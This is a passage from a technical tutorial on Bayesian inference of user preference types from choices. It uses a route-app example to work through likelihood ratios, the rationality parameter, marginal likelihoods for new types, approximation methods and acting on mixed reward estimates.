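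Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. *Agentic-Priors* states this assumption, and real choices can violate it. If someone takes the quiet route on Monday and repeats it out of habit on Tuesday and Wednesday, the three trips are closer to one decision than to three, and the right weight for type B would be nearer 41% than 89%.

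### How many choices it takes

The effect of each choice is easiest to see in the log of the odds between the two known types:

log(w_B / w_A) = log(n_B / n_A) + Σ_i log [P(a_i | s_i, r_B) / P(a_i | s_i, r_A)]

For the app, this starts at ln(15/85) = −1.73. Each quiet choice adds ln 4 = 1.39 and each fast one subtracts 1.39. A type B newcomer chooses the quiet route 80% of the time, so the average change per choice is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of type B's behaviour from type A's:

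D(B‖A) = Σ_a P_B(a) log [P_B(a) / P_A(a)]

Dividing the starting deficit by the average gain gives a rule of thumb for the number of choices that a type B newcomer needs to draw level with type A:

n ≈ ln(n_A / n_B) / D(B‖A) = ln(85/15) / 0.83 ≈ 2.1

To reach 90% against type A, the newcomer also needs to gain ln 9 = 2.20 in log-odds, which brings the total to 4.7 choices. With more than two known types, the same formula applies to each rival, and the number of choices needed is the largest of the results.

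The formula gives an average, and chance matters over so few choices. Type B leads for only 64% of type B newcomers after two choices, 82% after four and 97% after ten. The number of choices needed also depends on type B's true rate, and the estimate of 80% has a standard error of six percentage points when 15 users have made three choices each. The number needed would be 2.6 if the true rate were 74% and 1.7 if it were 86%.

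The requirement grows quickly as the types' behavior becomes more similar. The next table keeps type A's rate at 20% and the user counts at 85 and 15, and moves type B's rate towards type A's.

| Type B's share of quiet choices | Divergence per choice | Choices needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 17 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 62 |
| 25% | 0.0074 | 235 |

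When the types are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. The user counts matter much less because they enter through a logarithm. If type A had 850 users instead of 85, a type B newcomer with an 80% quiet rate would need only 2.8 more choices.

The gap between two types' choice probabilities isn't, by itself, a reliable guide to how many demonstrations are needed to tell them apart. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021), which studies a learner in one of several hidden environments, notes that a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence can greatly shorten the trajectory needed to identify the environment, even when the total difference in probabilities stays the same. Suppose 15 of 100 earlier users belong to type A and 85 to type B. If type A takes the quiet route 50% of the time and type B 40%, it takes about 85 choices from a new type A user before the two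 types look equally likely. If the rates are 11% and 1%, it takes about 10, because a choice that type B almost never makes is strong evidence against type B.

The same paper sets a much stricter standard than equal likelihoods. It calls environments well separated if, in nearly every trajectory, the wrong environment's likelihood is a tiny fraction of the right one's. For two environments and a target failure probability of 10%, that fraction is at most 1 in 160,000. A type B newcomer to the route app would need about 14 choices to reach this ratio on average, and more to reach it nearly every time. A mathematical guarantee needs this margin, but a navigation app can work with much less certainty because a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

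### Demonstrations that don't separate the types

The figure of 0.83 per choice assumes that every trip involves a conflict between speed and quiet. On some trips one route is both faster and quieter, and both types take it equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For hidden groups whose environments respond differently to the same actions, *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) makes the general point that no method can tell the groups apart if the trajectories never visit a situation where they differ. If only one trip in five involves a conflict, a type B newcomer needs 10.4 trips on average to reach even odds instead of 2.1, unless the app can choose more informative trips to ask about.

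Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiment with three experts shows what happens when types overlap through most of a task. The third expert sought black objects and avoided green ones. They report that the sampler found the right number of types, three, but its grouping had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.58. This was partly because the randomly generated grid contained no blue objects, so the expert who was meant to seek blue and avoid red could only avoid red. The missing blue objects did no harm in the test with two experts, because seeking red and avoiding red are opposites. However, an expert who is only avoiding red can go almost anywhere, including towards the black objects that the third expert sought.

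Katupilla and Lakshminath then checked 20 more random layouts and found one that contained red, blue and black objects, where the index was 0.48. The sampler held three groups between sweeps 150 and 250 but repeatedly merged the blue-seeker's trajectories with the black-seeker's, because blue objects dominated more than half of the grid. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the sampler identified three types in all runs, so the count of three deserves some caution. Two layouts are also too few to give a typical figure. Still, the result supports the paper's main conclusion that different reward functions must also produce different behaviour in the particular environment.

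Adding earlier users doesn't remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues simulated four groups of walkers on an 80-cell grid by combining two rewards, which favoured opposite corners, with two levels of randomness. Their method learned the groups from earlier trajectories, then assigned 300 new trajectories of the same length to them. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for these assignments, averaged over 50 repetitions.

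| Actions per trajectory | 50 earlier trajectories | 300 earlier trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With ten actions per trajectory, the larger set of earlier data cut the error in the learned rewards from 0.28 to 0.12, yet the placements barely improved. Better knowledge of the types can't make up for having very few actions from a new user. The index counts a placement as wrong if the reward is right but the level of randomness is wrong, so it understates how well the method identified rewards alone.

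All of these tests used invented preferences, but *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) started from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. It subtracted each person's average rating, so that harsh and generous raters with the same taste would look alike, and then grouped people by genre preference into four types, which made up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of the total. After 20 ratings, Bayes' rule identified the right type 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 42% for always choosing the most common type.

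In the invented route app, the same rule would be right for more than 99% of newcomers after 20 choices, so a film rating carries much less information than a route choice. Even the 82% is optimistic for real people. Samanta and colleagues chose types that a Bayesian calculation could distinguish, and they simulated the new users' ratings from the same four type profiles that the calculation used, which real viewers don't fit exactly.

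Samanta and colleagues also asked seven language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to infer the type from the ratings. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the exact ones, from 0 for identical to 100 for no overlap. The largest model scored 45 and the two smallest scored 61. Part of this distance was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the exact calculation used the full distribution. The models belong to families released in 2024, and newer ones may do better. But when the rating profiles are already known, the exact calculation for four types takes a few additions per rating, so there is little reason to replace it with a language model.

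### When the rationality parameter is wrong

The route app's figures assume β = 1 for everyone. With the rewards held fixed, each quiet choice multiplies the odds of type B over type A by 4^β, so the assumed β determines how much each choice counts. The table gives the weight of type B against type A and leaves out the small weight of the new type.

| Assumed β | Change in odds per quiet choice | After one | After two | After three |
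|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×2 | 26% | 41% | 59% |
| 1 | ×4 | 41% | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | ×16 | 74% | 98% | 99.9% |

If the newcomer follows preferences half as reliably as the earlier users did, the probability of type B after three quiet choices should be only 59%, but an app that assumes β = 1 puts it at 92%. If the newcomer is twice as reliable, the probability should already be 74% after one quiet choice, but the app puts it at 41%.

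Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. They explain that if a person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes, so a low value does little harm. But if the person makes a mistake, its probability under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a single mistake can make a system that assumes a high β nearly certain of the wrong reward.

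They advise erring on the low side when choosing β, but their argument that this is safe assumes a uniform prior, under which every reward starts out equally likely. The route app's prior is 85 to 15 in favor of type A. If β is too low, this prior dominates for longer, which helps with type A newcomers but delays the recognition of type B ones. At β = 0.5, three quiet choices in a row barely put type B ahead.

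Measuring β would be better than guessing it. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, this requires feedback on a reward the system already knows. Ghosal and colleagues gave people four known reward functions to pursue and collected five responses for each, 20 in total. In simulations, the β fitted this way worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 did when the person was very inconsistent. But 20 calibration questions are a lot to ask of a newcomer who has made three choices. The app could more easily calibrate a sample of its earlier users and assume that newcomers are about as reliable.

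Another safeguard limits the influence of any one choice. The survey describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. Each option in a two-way choice then has a probability between 5% and 95%, so one such choice can change the odds between two types by at most a factor of 19, however large β is.

No value of β fully describes a person who makes systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted walker on a grid who heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps the walker considers. Under a Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the two rewards are about equal. In the paper's tests, assuming a Boltzmann model with β = 10 for people with other kinds of irrationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. But Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting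 β worked well despite several systematic biases, in simulation and with real users. The two results may be compatible, because β = 10 is a high setting and part of the damage could come from the overconfidence that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

β can also vary from one demonstration to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for the comparisons that people make between language models' answers, so that a comparison which probably reflects a bias counts for less. It suits the route app well, because the log of the odds between types A and B changes by exactly 1.39β with each choice. If the app had preselected the fast route on some screens, it could give the choices made there a β of 0.5, and each would then count for half as much as a choice between two unmarked routes.

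## Scoring the possibility of a new type

A known type's score is a single likelihood, but a new type's score is the marginal likelihood, an average over every reward that the base distribution allows. In the route app, this means averaging over p, the chance of choosing the quiet route, which is uniform between 0 and 1. For a newcomer who chooses the quiet route q times in n trips, the average is

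P(D | new) = ∫ p^q (1 − p)^(n−q) dp = q!(n − q)!/(n + 1)!

For three quiet choices in a row it is 3!0!/4! = 1/4, which is where the new type's posterior weight of 2.9% came from.

### Why averaging counts against a new type

Three quiet choices have a probability of 51% under type B, which is twice their likelihood under a new type. A new type with p = 1 would make them certain, but the new type's likelihood is an average over all possible values of p, and most of those values make three quiet choices unlikely.

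Predicting the choices one at a time gives the same number. The new type's probability of a quiet choice is 1/2 before the first trip, 2/3 after one quiet choice, and 3/4 after two. The product of the three is 1/4. In general, after q quiet choices in n trips, the next choice is quiet with probability (q + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession applied to one person's choices. Type B gives a quiet choice a probability of 80% from the first trip, because it draws on earlier users' choices. The new type starts without that information, and its poor early predictions stay in the product however many choices follow.

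Llorente, Martino and colleagues separate the two effects in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), a review of methods for this calculation. They write the marginal likelihood as

P(D | new) = ℓ_max × W

where ℓ_max is the likelihood under the best-fitting reward and W, the Occam factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the prior fits the data nearly as well. Take a newcomer who chooses the quiet route on 10 of 20 trips. The best-fitting value is p = 50%, with a likelihood of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. At p = 40% the likelihood is two thirds of that, at 30% it is 17%, and at 20% it is about 1%. The average over all values of p is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, so W = 0.27.

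The Occam factor also lets demonstrations count against a new type. If the newcomer chooses the quiet route on 4 of 20 trips, exactly type A's rate, the likelihood is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ under type A but averages 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ over possible new types. The weight on a new type therefore falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, even though some new type could fit just as well as type A.

### The evenly split user

Someone who takes each route half the time resembles neither known type. The table gives the posterior weight of a new type for such a user at three values of the concentration parameter.

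| Choices so far, half of them quiet | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 14.7% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% |
| 30 | 26.5% | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| 40 | 74.5% | 93.6% | 98.7% |

After 20 choices with α = 1, the app still gives type A 69% and type B 12%, because an even split doesn't change their odds of 85 to 15.

The delay comes from the small gain per choice and the new type's initial deficit. When a user splits evenly, each choice adds, on average, ln 1.25 = 0.22 to the log-odds of the new type against either known type. The new type starts ln 100 = 4.6 behind the two known types combined, and the Occam factor adds about 1.5 to the deficit. Dividing 6.1 by 0.22 gives about 27 choices, and the exact calculation puts the new type ahead at 28. Raising α from 1 to 5 shortens the delay by only about seven choices, because the log-odds depend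 on ln α.

In this example, perfectly consistent choices don't reveal a new type any sooner. A user who always takes the quiet route is a more extreme version of type B, and the probability of a new type is 5% after 10 such choices, 22% after 20 and 63% after 30. No sequence of three choices raises it above 2.9%. Asking a question that a new type would probably answer differently from the known ones can reveal it sooner than observing ordinary trips.

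### Computing the average without a formula

The integral reduces to the factorial formula because the uniform prior is conjugate to the likelihood of a two-way choice. In a longer task, the reward affects behaviour through a planning problem, so the integral has no closed form. Several approximations are in use, and they can be tested on the route app because its exact answer is known.

The most direct one draws many rewards from the base distribution and averages their likelihoods:

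P(D | new) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s P(D | r_s), with each r_s drawn from G0

For the evenly split user after 20 choices, 100 draws give an estimated probability of 19% for the new type, with an error of about two percentage points, and 1,000 draws reduce the error to 0.6 points. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of reward features. If routes differ in several independent features, such as noise, shade and hills, and the new user splits 20 choices evenly on each, estimating the marginal likelihood to within 10% takes about 170 draws for one feature, 13,000 for five and 1.8 million for ten.

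In a longer task, each draw also requires the system to solve a planning problem. *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) describes the same difficulty in engineering models, where most of the computing goes into the many simulations needed for an accurate average. The draws don't depend on the newcomer, so a system can plan for them once, as it does for the known types, and reuse the results for everybody. Importance sampling also reduces the number of draws needed. It draws rewards from a distribution q concentrated on rewards that fit the newcomer's demonstrations well, then multiplies each likelihood by G0(r)/q(r) to correct for drawing from q instead of G0.

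Many samplers for learning reward types score a new type using one reward drawn from the prior. Katupilla and Lakshminath score a new group as α times the likelihood under a single such reward. Rajasekaran and colleagues draw one reward in each pass over the data and use it to score every demonstration. For the evenly split user after 20 choices, one draw gives the new type a weight between 0% and 46%, depending on the reward drawn. The average of these weights over many draws is 15%, while the exact weight is 19%. After 30 choices, the average is 33% and the exact weight is 64%.

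*Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) explains why this bias usually disfavors new types. The rewards that fit one person's data may occupy a small part of the prior, especially when there are many features, and a handful of draws can easily miss it. In the app, 35% of draws fit the 20 even choices at least as well as the average does. With ten such features, a single draw has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of doing so on all of them.

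Neal also shows how to use prior draws without long-run bias. His Algorithm 8 adds m temporary types with rewards drawn from G0, each with prior weight α/m. If the observation being reassigned is alone in its type, that type's reward stays on the list as one of the m. Without this step, the algorithm would discard a good reward as soon as it found one, and the next draws would probably contain nothing as good. Choi and Kim use another of Neal's valid methods to group the earlier data. It proposes a type according to the prior weights, draws a reward if the type is new, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

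Both methods are exact only over a long run of repeated updates. If an app uses the single-draw formula just once to place a new user, the result is still noisy and the guarantee of exactness no longer applies.

When the reward is a neural network, it can be harder to notice that a new type is scored with a single draw. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) gives each type its own small network on top of a shared one and scores a new type with a freshly initialised network. The initialisation scheme then serves as the base distribution, although nobody chose it to describe people. If the initial rewards are all close to zero, the new type represents someone who chooses at random. In the app, 20 quiet choices in a row would then have a likelihood of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, compared with 1/21 under the uniform prior,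 so the app would practically never recognise a perfectly consistent newcomer as new.

The Laplace approximation replaces the sampling with calculus. It finds the reward r̂ that maximises P(D | r) G0(r), measures how sharply this product falls away around the peak, and treats the peak as a bell curve whose area is known:

P(D | new) ≈ P(D | r̂) × G0(r̂) × (2π)^(F/2) / √det H

F is the number of reward features, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log[P(D | r) G0(r)] at r̂. The approximation is about 1% too low for the evenly split user after 20 choices. It is 8% too low for three quiet choices, where the true curve is lopsided, but that error is still small compared with the uncertainty about α.

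The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a cruder approximation that multiplies the maximum likelihood by n^(−F/2) and ignores the prior. It is fairly accurate after 20 choices, but after three quiet choices it gives 0.58 instead of the exact 0.25.

| Method | After 10 even choices | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 3.3% | 19.0% | 64.3% |
| Laplace approximation | 3.3% | 18.8% | 64.2% |
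| BIC | 2.9% | 16.2% | 59.6% |
| One prior draw, on average | 3.2% | 14.8% | 32.7% |
| Best-fitting reward only | 8.5% | 46.4% | 89.0% |

The Laplace approximation seems to offer the best trade-off between accuracy and computation for a new user, but the route app is an easy case with one feature and one peak. In a longer task, very different rewards may explain the same trajectory, and an approximation around one peak leaves out the others. The maximum in the planning equations also puts kinks in the likelihood, so the second derivatives may not exist at the peak, where the approximation uses them. Importance sampling around the same peak is a sensible check.

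### A maximum where an average belongs

The last row of the table comes from the method that Choi and Kim propose for exactly this situation, a new trajectory arriving after the earlier data have been grouped. They want the newcomer's expected reward without any further sampling. The known types are already single points, so the only obstacle is the continuous base distribution. They replace it with one point, r̂, and obtain

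E[r | D] ≈ (1/Z) [α P(D | r̂) r̂ + Σ_s Σ_k (n_k^(s)/S) P(D | r_k^(s)) r_k^(s)]

where Z makes the weights sum to one and the sums run over their S sampled groupings. They choose r̂ as the reward that best explains the new trajectory on its own, taking the prior into account. This is the peak that the Laplace approximation also starts from.

r̂ depends on the demonstrations it scores, which is a problem because a prior must be fixed before the data arrive, and this one shifts to fit them. Llorente and colleagues show that the marginal likelihood can reach its upper limit, ℓ_max, only if the prior puts all its weight on the best-fitting parameter, and that such a prior applies no penalty for complexity. Choi and Kim's r̂ fits the data slightly less closely, because the base distribution pulls it towards typical values. In the app, it still gives three quiet choices a likelihood of 0.51, about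 twice the exact value of 0.25.

For the evenly split user, the pull toward the centre of the prior makes no difference, because the user's 50% rate is already there. The formula uses a likelihood of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the average over the prior is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. As a result, it gives the new type a probability of 46% after 20 choices, when the correct probability is 19%.

The error has a worse consequence for ordinary users. A best-fitting reward fits a newcomer's choices about as well as the correct known type does, so those choices can hardly ever lower the weight on a new type. For the user who matched type A exactly with 4 quiet choices in 20, the exact weight on a new type falls to 0.3%, while Choi and Kim's formula leaves it at 1.1%, roughly where it started.

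The formula overstates the new type's likelihood much more when there are more features. After 20 choices that split evenly on each feature, it overstates the likelihood by a factor of 3.7 with one feature, 14 with two independent features, and about 690 with five. A factor of 690 turns a 1% probability of a new type into 87%. Lowering α can't correct this in general, because the factor depends on the new user's data. With one feature, it is 2.7 after ten evenly split choices and 4.5 after thirty.

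Choi and Kim wanted a good reward estimate, and the weight on a new type was a by-product. If r̂ is close to the reward of the right known type, giving a new type too much weight hardly changes the estimate. A long trajectory may also favour one type so strongly that a factor of 14 makes no difference. Their simulated highway experiment couldn't have exposed the problem clearly, because all the new trajectories came from drivers whose styles were already in the earlier data. The factor does matter when the system must decide from a few demonstrations whether to start a new type. The system has already computed r̂, so it can remove most of the error by multiplying by the remaining terms of the Laplace formula.

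### What a wide prior assumes about people

The integral depends on the base distribution, even when it is computed exactly. When nothing is known about a new type's reward, a very wide prior looks like the modest choice because it seems to leave every possibility open. An example is a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 on d, the reward of the quiet route minus that of the fast one.

Rewards turn into behaviour through the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2.2 is enough for someone to choose the better route 90% of the time, and nearly all of this prior's mass is on differences far larger than 2.2. Under this prior, almost every new type therefore chooses nearly deterministically. The next table shows the effect on two new users after 20 choices, with α = 1.

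| Prior on d | New types that pick one route over 90% of the time | Evenly split user: weight on "new" | Always-quiet user: weight on "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3% | 26% | 4% |
| Uniform chance of choosing quiet | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 66% | 7% | 59% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 83% | 4% | 68% |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 98% | 0.4% | 74% |

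Widening the prior lowers the probability the app assigns to the evenly split user being new and raises it for the always-quiet user. Raising α can't correct both shifts, because it increases both probabilities. With a standard deviation of 10, α = 6 would bring the evenly split user back to 19% but put the always-quiet user at 93%.

This is a version of Lindley's paradox, also called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that a conventional significance test and a Bayesian comparison of an exact hypothesis with a spread-out one can disagree about the same data. In the app, type A is the exact hypothesis and a new type is the spread-out one. Suppose a user chooses the quiet route on 28 of 100 trips, two standard errors above type A's rate of 20%. A test at the 5% level would reject type A. But the data are 1.4 times as probable under type A as under a new type with a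 uniform prior, even before the user counts are included. With 2,080 quiet choices in 10,000 trips, also two standard errors above 20%, the data are about 14 times as probable under type A. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) states that, in general, if the distance in standard errors stays fixed, the evidence for the exact hypothesis grows without limit as the sample grows.

The width of the prior has a similar effect. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) credits M. S. Bartlett, also in 1957, with stressing how sensitive the comparison is to this width. In the textbook case, where the data are a measurement with normal errors, widening a prior that already covers the measured value lowers the score of the spread-out hypothesis towards zero. In the route app, a perfectly consistent user is an exception. Llorente and colleagues show that the Occam factor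 shrinks to zero as a uniform prior widens if the likelihood has a finite total area over all parameter values. The evenly split user's likelihood has a finite area because it falls to zero for large rewards in either direction. The always-quiet user's likelihood approaches 1 as d grows, so its area is infinite, and a wider prior moves that user's marginal likelihood towards 1/2.

Some published settings look narrow but are wide in this sense. Katupilla and Lakshminath use a standard normal prior for each feature weight, with β = 5. In a single choice between two squares of their grid that differ only in whether the nearest object is red or blue, the reward difference has a standard deviation of 1.4, or 7 after multiplying by β. About three quarters of the new types in their prior would therefore pick one of the squares more than 90% of the time, even before counting the rewards of later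 steps.

It is better to choose the prior by the behaviour it implies, which can be checked by drawing some rewards, simulating what people with those rewards would do, and seeing whether they look like plausible users. The app's uniform prior on p does this directly. For longer tasks, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) takes another approach, requiring each reward function to be non-negative and to sum to one over all situations. This fixes the reward's scale and separates it from the parameter for how reliably people follow it. That parameter has its own prior, so the size of the rewards can no longer introduce a hidden assumption about consistency.

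The earlier users could also inform the base distribution, but Neal points out that each type counts only once in this calculation, however many members it has, because the members share one draw from G0. The app's 100 users therefore amount to two draws. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by learning a mixture prior over users from completed sessions, without requiring that users fall into discrete types. An unusual user who falls between two types then doesn't need a new one. In tests on a tutoring chatbot, with students simulated by a language model, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss from showing randomly chosen pairs of answers. This result supports learning the prior, but it doesn't show how well the method would recognise a truly new kind of user.

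### A new type or an inconsistent old one

A new user who fits no known type may have different preferences, or may have a known type's preferences and follow them carelessly. None of the three hypotheses considered so far accounts for carelessness, so all evidence of it counts as evidence for a new type.

Suppose the app allows for careless users by assuming that one in ten users of either type has a rationality parameter between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After 20 evenly split choices, the careless versions of types A and B together have 76% of the posterior weight, the reliable versions have 19%, and a new type has only 5%, down from 19% when the app ignores carelessness. The careless versions have most of the weight because a careless type A user has a quiet rate between 20% and 50%, which is much closer to an even split than most new types would be. The one-in-ten figure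 is an assumption, but some such figure is unavoidable, because leaving careless users out sets it to zero.

The system makes a similar mistake when it treats a known type's reward as exact, because uncertainty about that type can then look like evidence for a new one. Type B's 80% rate might come from only 45 choices by earlier users. If the app averages over the rates compatible with those choices, starting from a uniform prior, 20 quiet choices in a row become 1.7 times as probable under type B as they were with the rate fixed at 80%. The weight on a new type for the always-quiet user then falls from 22% to 14%.

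Rajasekaran and colleagues ran into the problem with simulated cars. They generated 25 demonstrations each of aggressive and evasive driving and expected two groups, but got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two large groups matched the two driving styles. The other ten demonstrations were inconsistent with the rest, which the paper attributes to the method that steered the simulated cars. The paper counts their separation as a strength because it kept them from contaminating the two main reward functions. This does help in learning the types, but it is a drawback when assigning a new user, because a fifth of the demonstrations ended up in types that match nobody's preferences. The setting of α probably contributed, since at α = 3 the expected number of types under the prior is about nine for 50 demonstrations.

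Choices with different stakes can help distinguish indifference from carelessness, which counts of choices between the same two options can't do. If the fast route saves two minutes on one trip and twenty on another, a careless type A user should take it more often on the second trip, while a user indifferent to both time and noise would not.

A new type's choices also tend to follow a pattern, unlike careless mistakes. Suppose that the 10 quiet choices were all in daylight and the 10 fast ones all after dark. Under a model with a single quiet rate, the weight on a new type is still 19%, as for any evenly split user. If the base distribution instead lets a new type have separate rates for day and night, each uniform, the marginal likelihood is 1/11 × 1/11 = 0.8%, about 32,000 times higher than before. The weight on a new type is then above 99.9%, and no degree of carelessness in types A or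 B comes close to explaining the data. Rajasekaran and colleagues suggest treating unexpected groups as a hint that the reward function lacks a feature. The app can recognise this user as a new type only if its designers included the time of day.

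## Choosing a reward to act on and a question to ask

After the newcomer chooses a quiet route once, the route app assigns a probability of 57.6% to type A, 40.7% to type B and 1.7% to a new type. It must now recommend a route for the next trip, and it may ask the newcomer a question first.

### From weights to a recommendation

Hard assignment treats the newcomer as a certain member of the most probable type. Here that is type A, so the app predicts a quiet choice on the next trip with probability 20%. Soft assignment keeps every hypothesis and averages their predictions:

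P(quiet next) = 0.576 × 0.2 + 0.407 × 0.8 + 0.017 × 2/3 = 45%

A system that keeps the weights can still choose its action in two ways. It can store the best policy for each known type, a policy being a rule for what to do in every situation, and pick the stored policy with the highest value on average over the types. Or it can average the rewards themselves and plan for the result:

r̄ = Σ_k w_k r_k + w_new E[r | D, new]

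The last term is the average reward of a new type, given what the newcomer has done. For a new type that has made one quiet choice, the average of d (the reward of the quiet route minus that of the fast one) is 1.0, so the app gets

d̄ = 0.576 × (−1.39) + 0.407 × 1.39 + 0.017 × 1.0 = −0.22

All three methods choose the fast route here, but they would differ if there were also a compromise route worth 0.3 less than the fast route to type A and 1.0 more to type B. Ignoring the small weight on the new type, the compromise is worth 0.24 more on average than the fast route, and the quiet route is worth 0.24 less. Planning for the mean reward therefore picks the compromise. Hard assignment never would, because the compromise is not the best route for any type, and a library that holds only each type's best policy doesn't contain it. Taking the compromise instead of the fast route reduces the expected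 loss, relative to knowing the newcomer's type, from 0.57 to 0.34.

When a system chooses from a library, it computes the value of each stored policy for each type only once and keeps the results in a small table. Every stored policy has also already been used with somebody. Planning for a mean reward means solving a new planning problem each time the weights change, which is trivial for three routes but slow for a robot. Rosman and colleagues choose from a library because their systems have to respond within a few trials. But they measure regret against the best policy in the library, so regret can be zero even for a visitor whom no stored policy suits.

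### Why the mean reward gives the best average result

The value of a policy is a sum over everything it does. Let f_π(s, a) be how often policy π takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. Then V(π; r) = Σ f_π(s, a) r(s, a), and averaging over the types gives

Σ_k w_k V(π; r_k) = Σ_{s,a} f_π(s, a) Σ_k w_k r_k(s, a) = V(π; r̄)

A policy's average value over the types equals its value under the average reward r̄, so the best policy for r̄ has the highest expected value. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) derive this rule for a set of clusters. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir had already proved it for any probability distribution over rewards, and showed that the same policy minimises the expected loss from every starting situation at once.

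The proof needs f_π to be the same for every type, so an action must have the same consequences for every user. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result for one given set of transition probabilities. If type B users mostly push prams and miss more green lights, the same route takes them through different situations. No single average reward gives the right answer in that case, so the app should calculate each type's value separately and average the values.

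The proof also assumes that the system carries out the whole plan. In the walk to the river, turning off the main road reduces the reward by 0.5 and leads to a choice between the quiet path and a street back. With d̄ = −0.22, turning off reduces the reward by at least 0.5 whatever happens next, so a self-driving wheelchair should stay on the main road. But if an app only suggests the turn and the walker decides at the river, turning off is worth −0.5 to type A and 0.89 to type B, as before. The average is 0.08, so the app should suggest the turn.

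### When averaging misleads

Rewards learned from choices have no natural unit. Only the product βd affects a two-way choice, so a system that fitted type B with β = 0.5 instead of 1 would give it d = 2.77. Type B's predicted behaviour and all the weights would stay the same, but the mean reward after one quiet choice would rise from −0.22 to +0.35, and the app would recommend the quiet route.

Putting every type on the same β removes the arbitrary difference in scale, but it also assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. It is better to express rewards in units of something people can trade. *Agentic-Priors* uses money, such as the price a traveller would pay to save an hour, and when money has no clear meaning it rates options from −100 to 100. The route app could use the number of extra minutes a user would walk for a quieter route. A minute may matter more to one person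 than to another, but this distorts comparisons much less than an arbitrary factor of two.

Averaging the rewards of types with opposite preferences cancels them out, as pooling did, so the mean reward describes a nearly indifferent user. This does little harm to a single recommendation, but it makes predictions about several trips less accurate. A user with the mean reward would choose the quiet route on both of the next two trips 20% of the time. The mixture gives 29%, because a type B user would probably choose it both times. An app that kept only the mean would also have no type probabilities to update after the user's second choice.

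*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five separate hypotheses about what a chatbot user might want, such as concise answers or cautious wording, and weights them by how well each predicts the user's choices between answers. It merges hypotheses that become too similar and replaces the lost ones with preferences that the others don't cover. This partly serves the purpose of adding a new type, but there is no rule for how much weight the new hypotheses should get. On a dataset of real people's choices, the system predicted the preferred answer 61% of the time after 20 turns, against 54% for the best competing method, which kept one running summary of the user. There were only 50 users, and the systems differed in more than the number of hypotheses, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from keeping several.

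Averaging the parameters of rewards gives the same result as averaging the rewards themselves if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but it can give a different result otherwise. For example, each type might prefer one level of formality from 1 to 5 and be satisfied only by an exact match. If a user has an even chance of preferring 1 or 5, the average parameter is 3, which satisfies neither type. Under the average reward, 1 and 5 each have an even chance of satisfying the user. Averaging the internal weights of two neural network rewards also need not produce a reward between them.

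Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally to using the posterior mean. In their example, five positions lie in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other jumps to the left end. The learner sees an expert choose the first action in every position. The optimal policy for the mean reward jumps when at the left end, which contradicts the demonstrations, while the most probable reward gives the expert's policy. They explain that the mean includes the infinitely many rewards that fit the behaviour badly.

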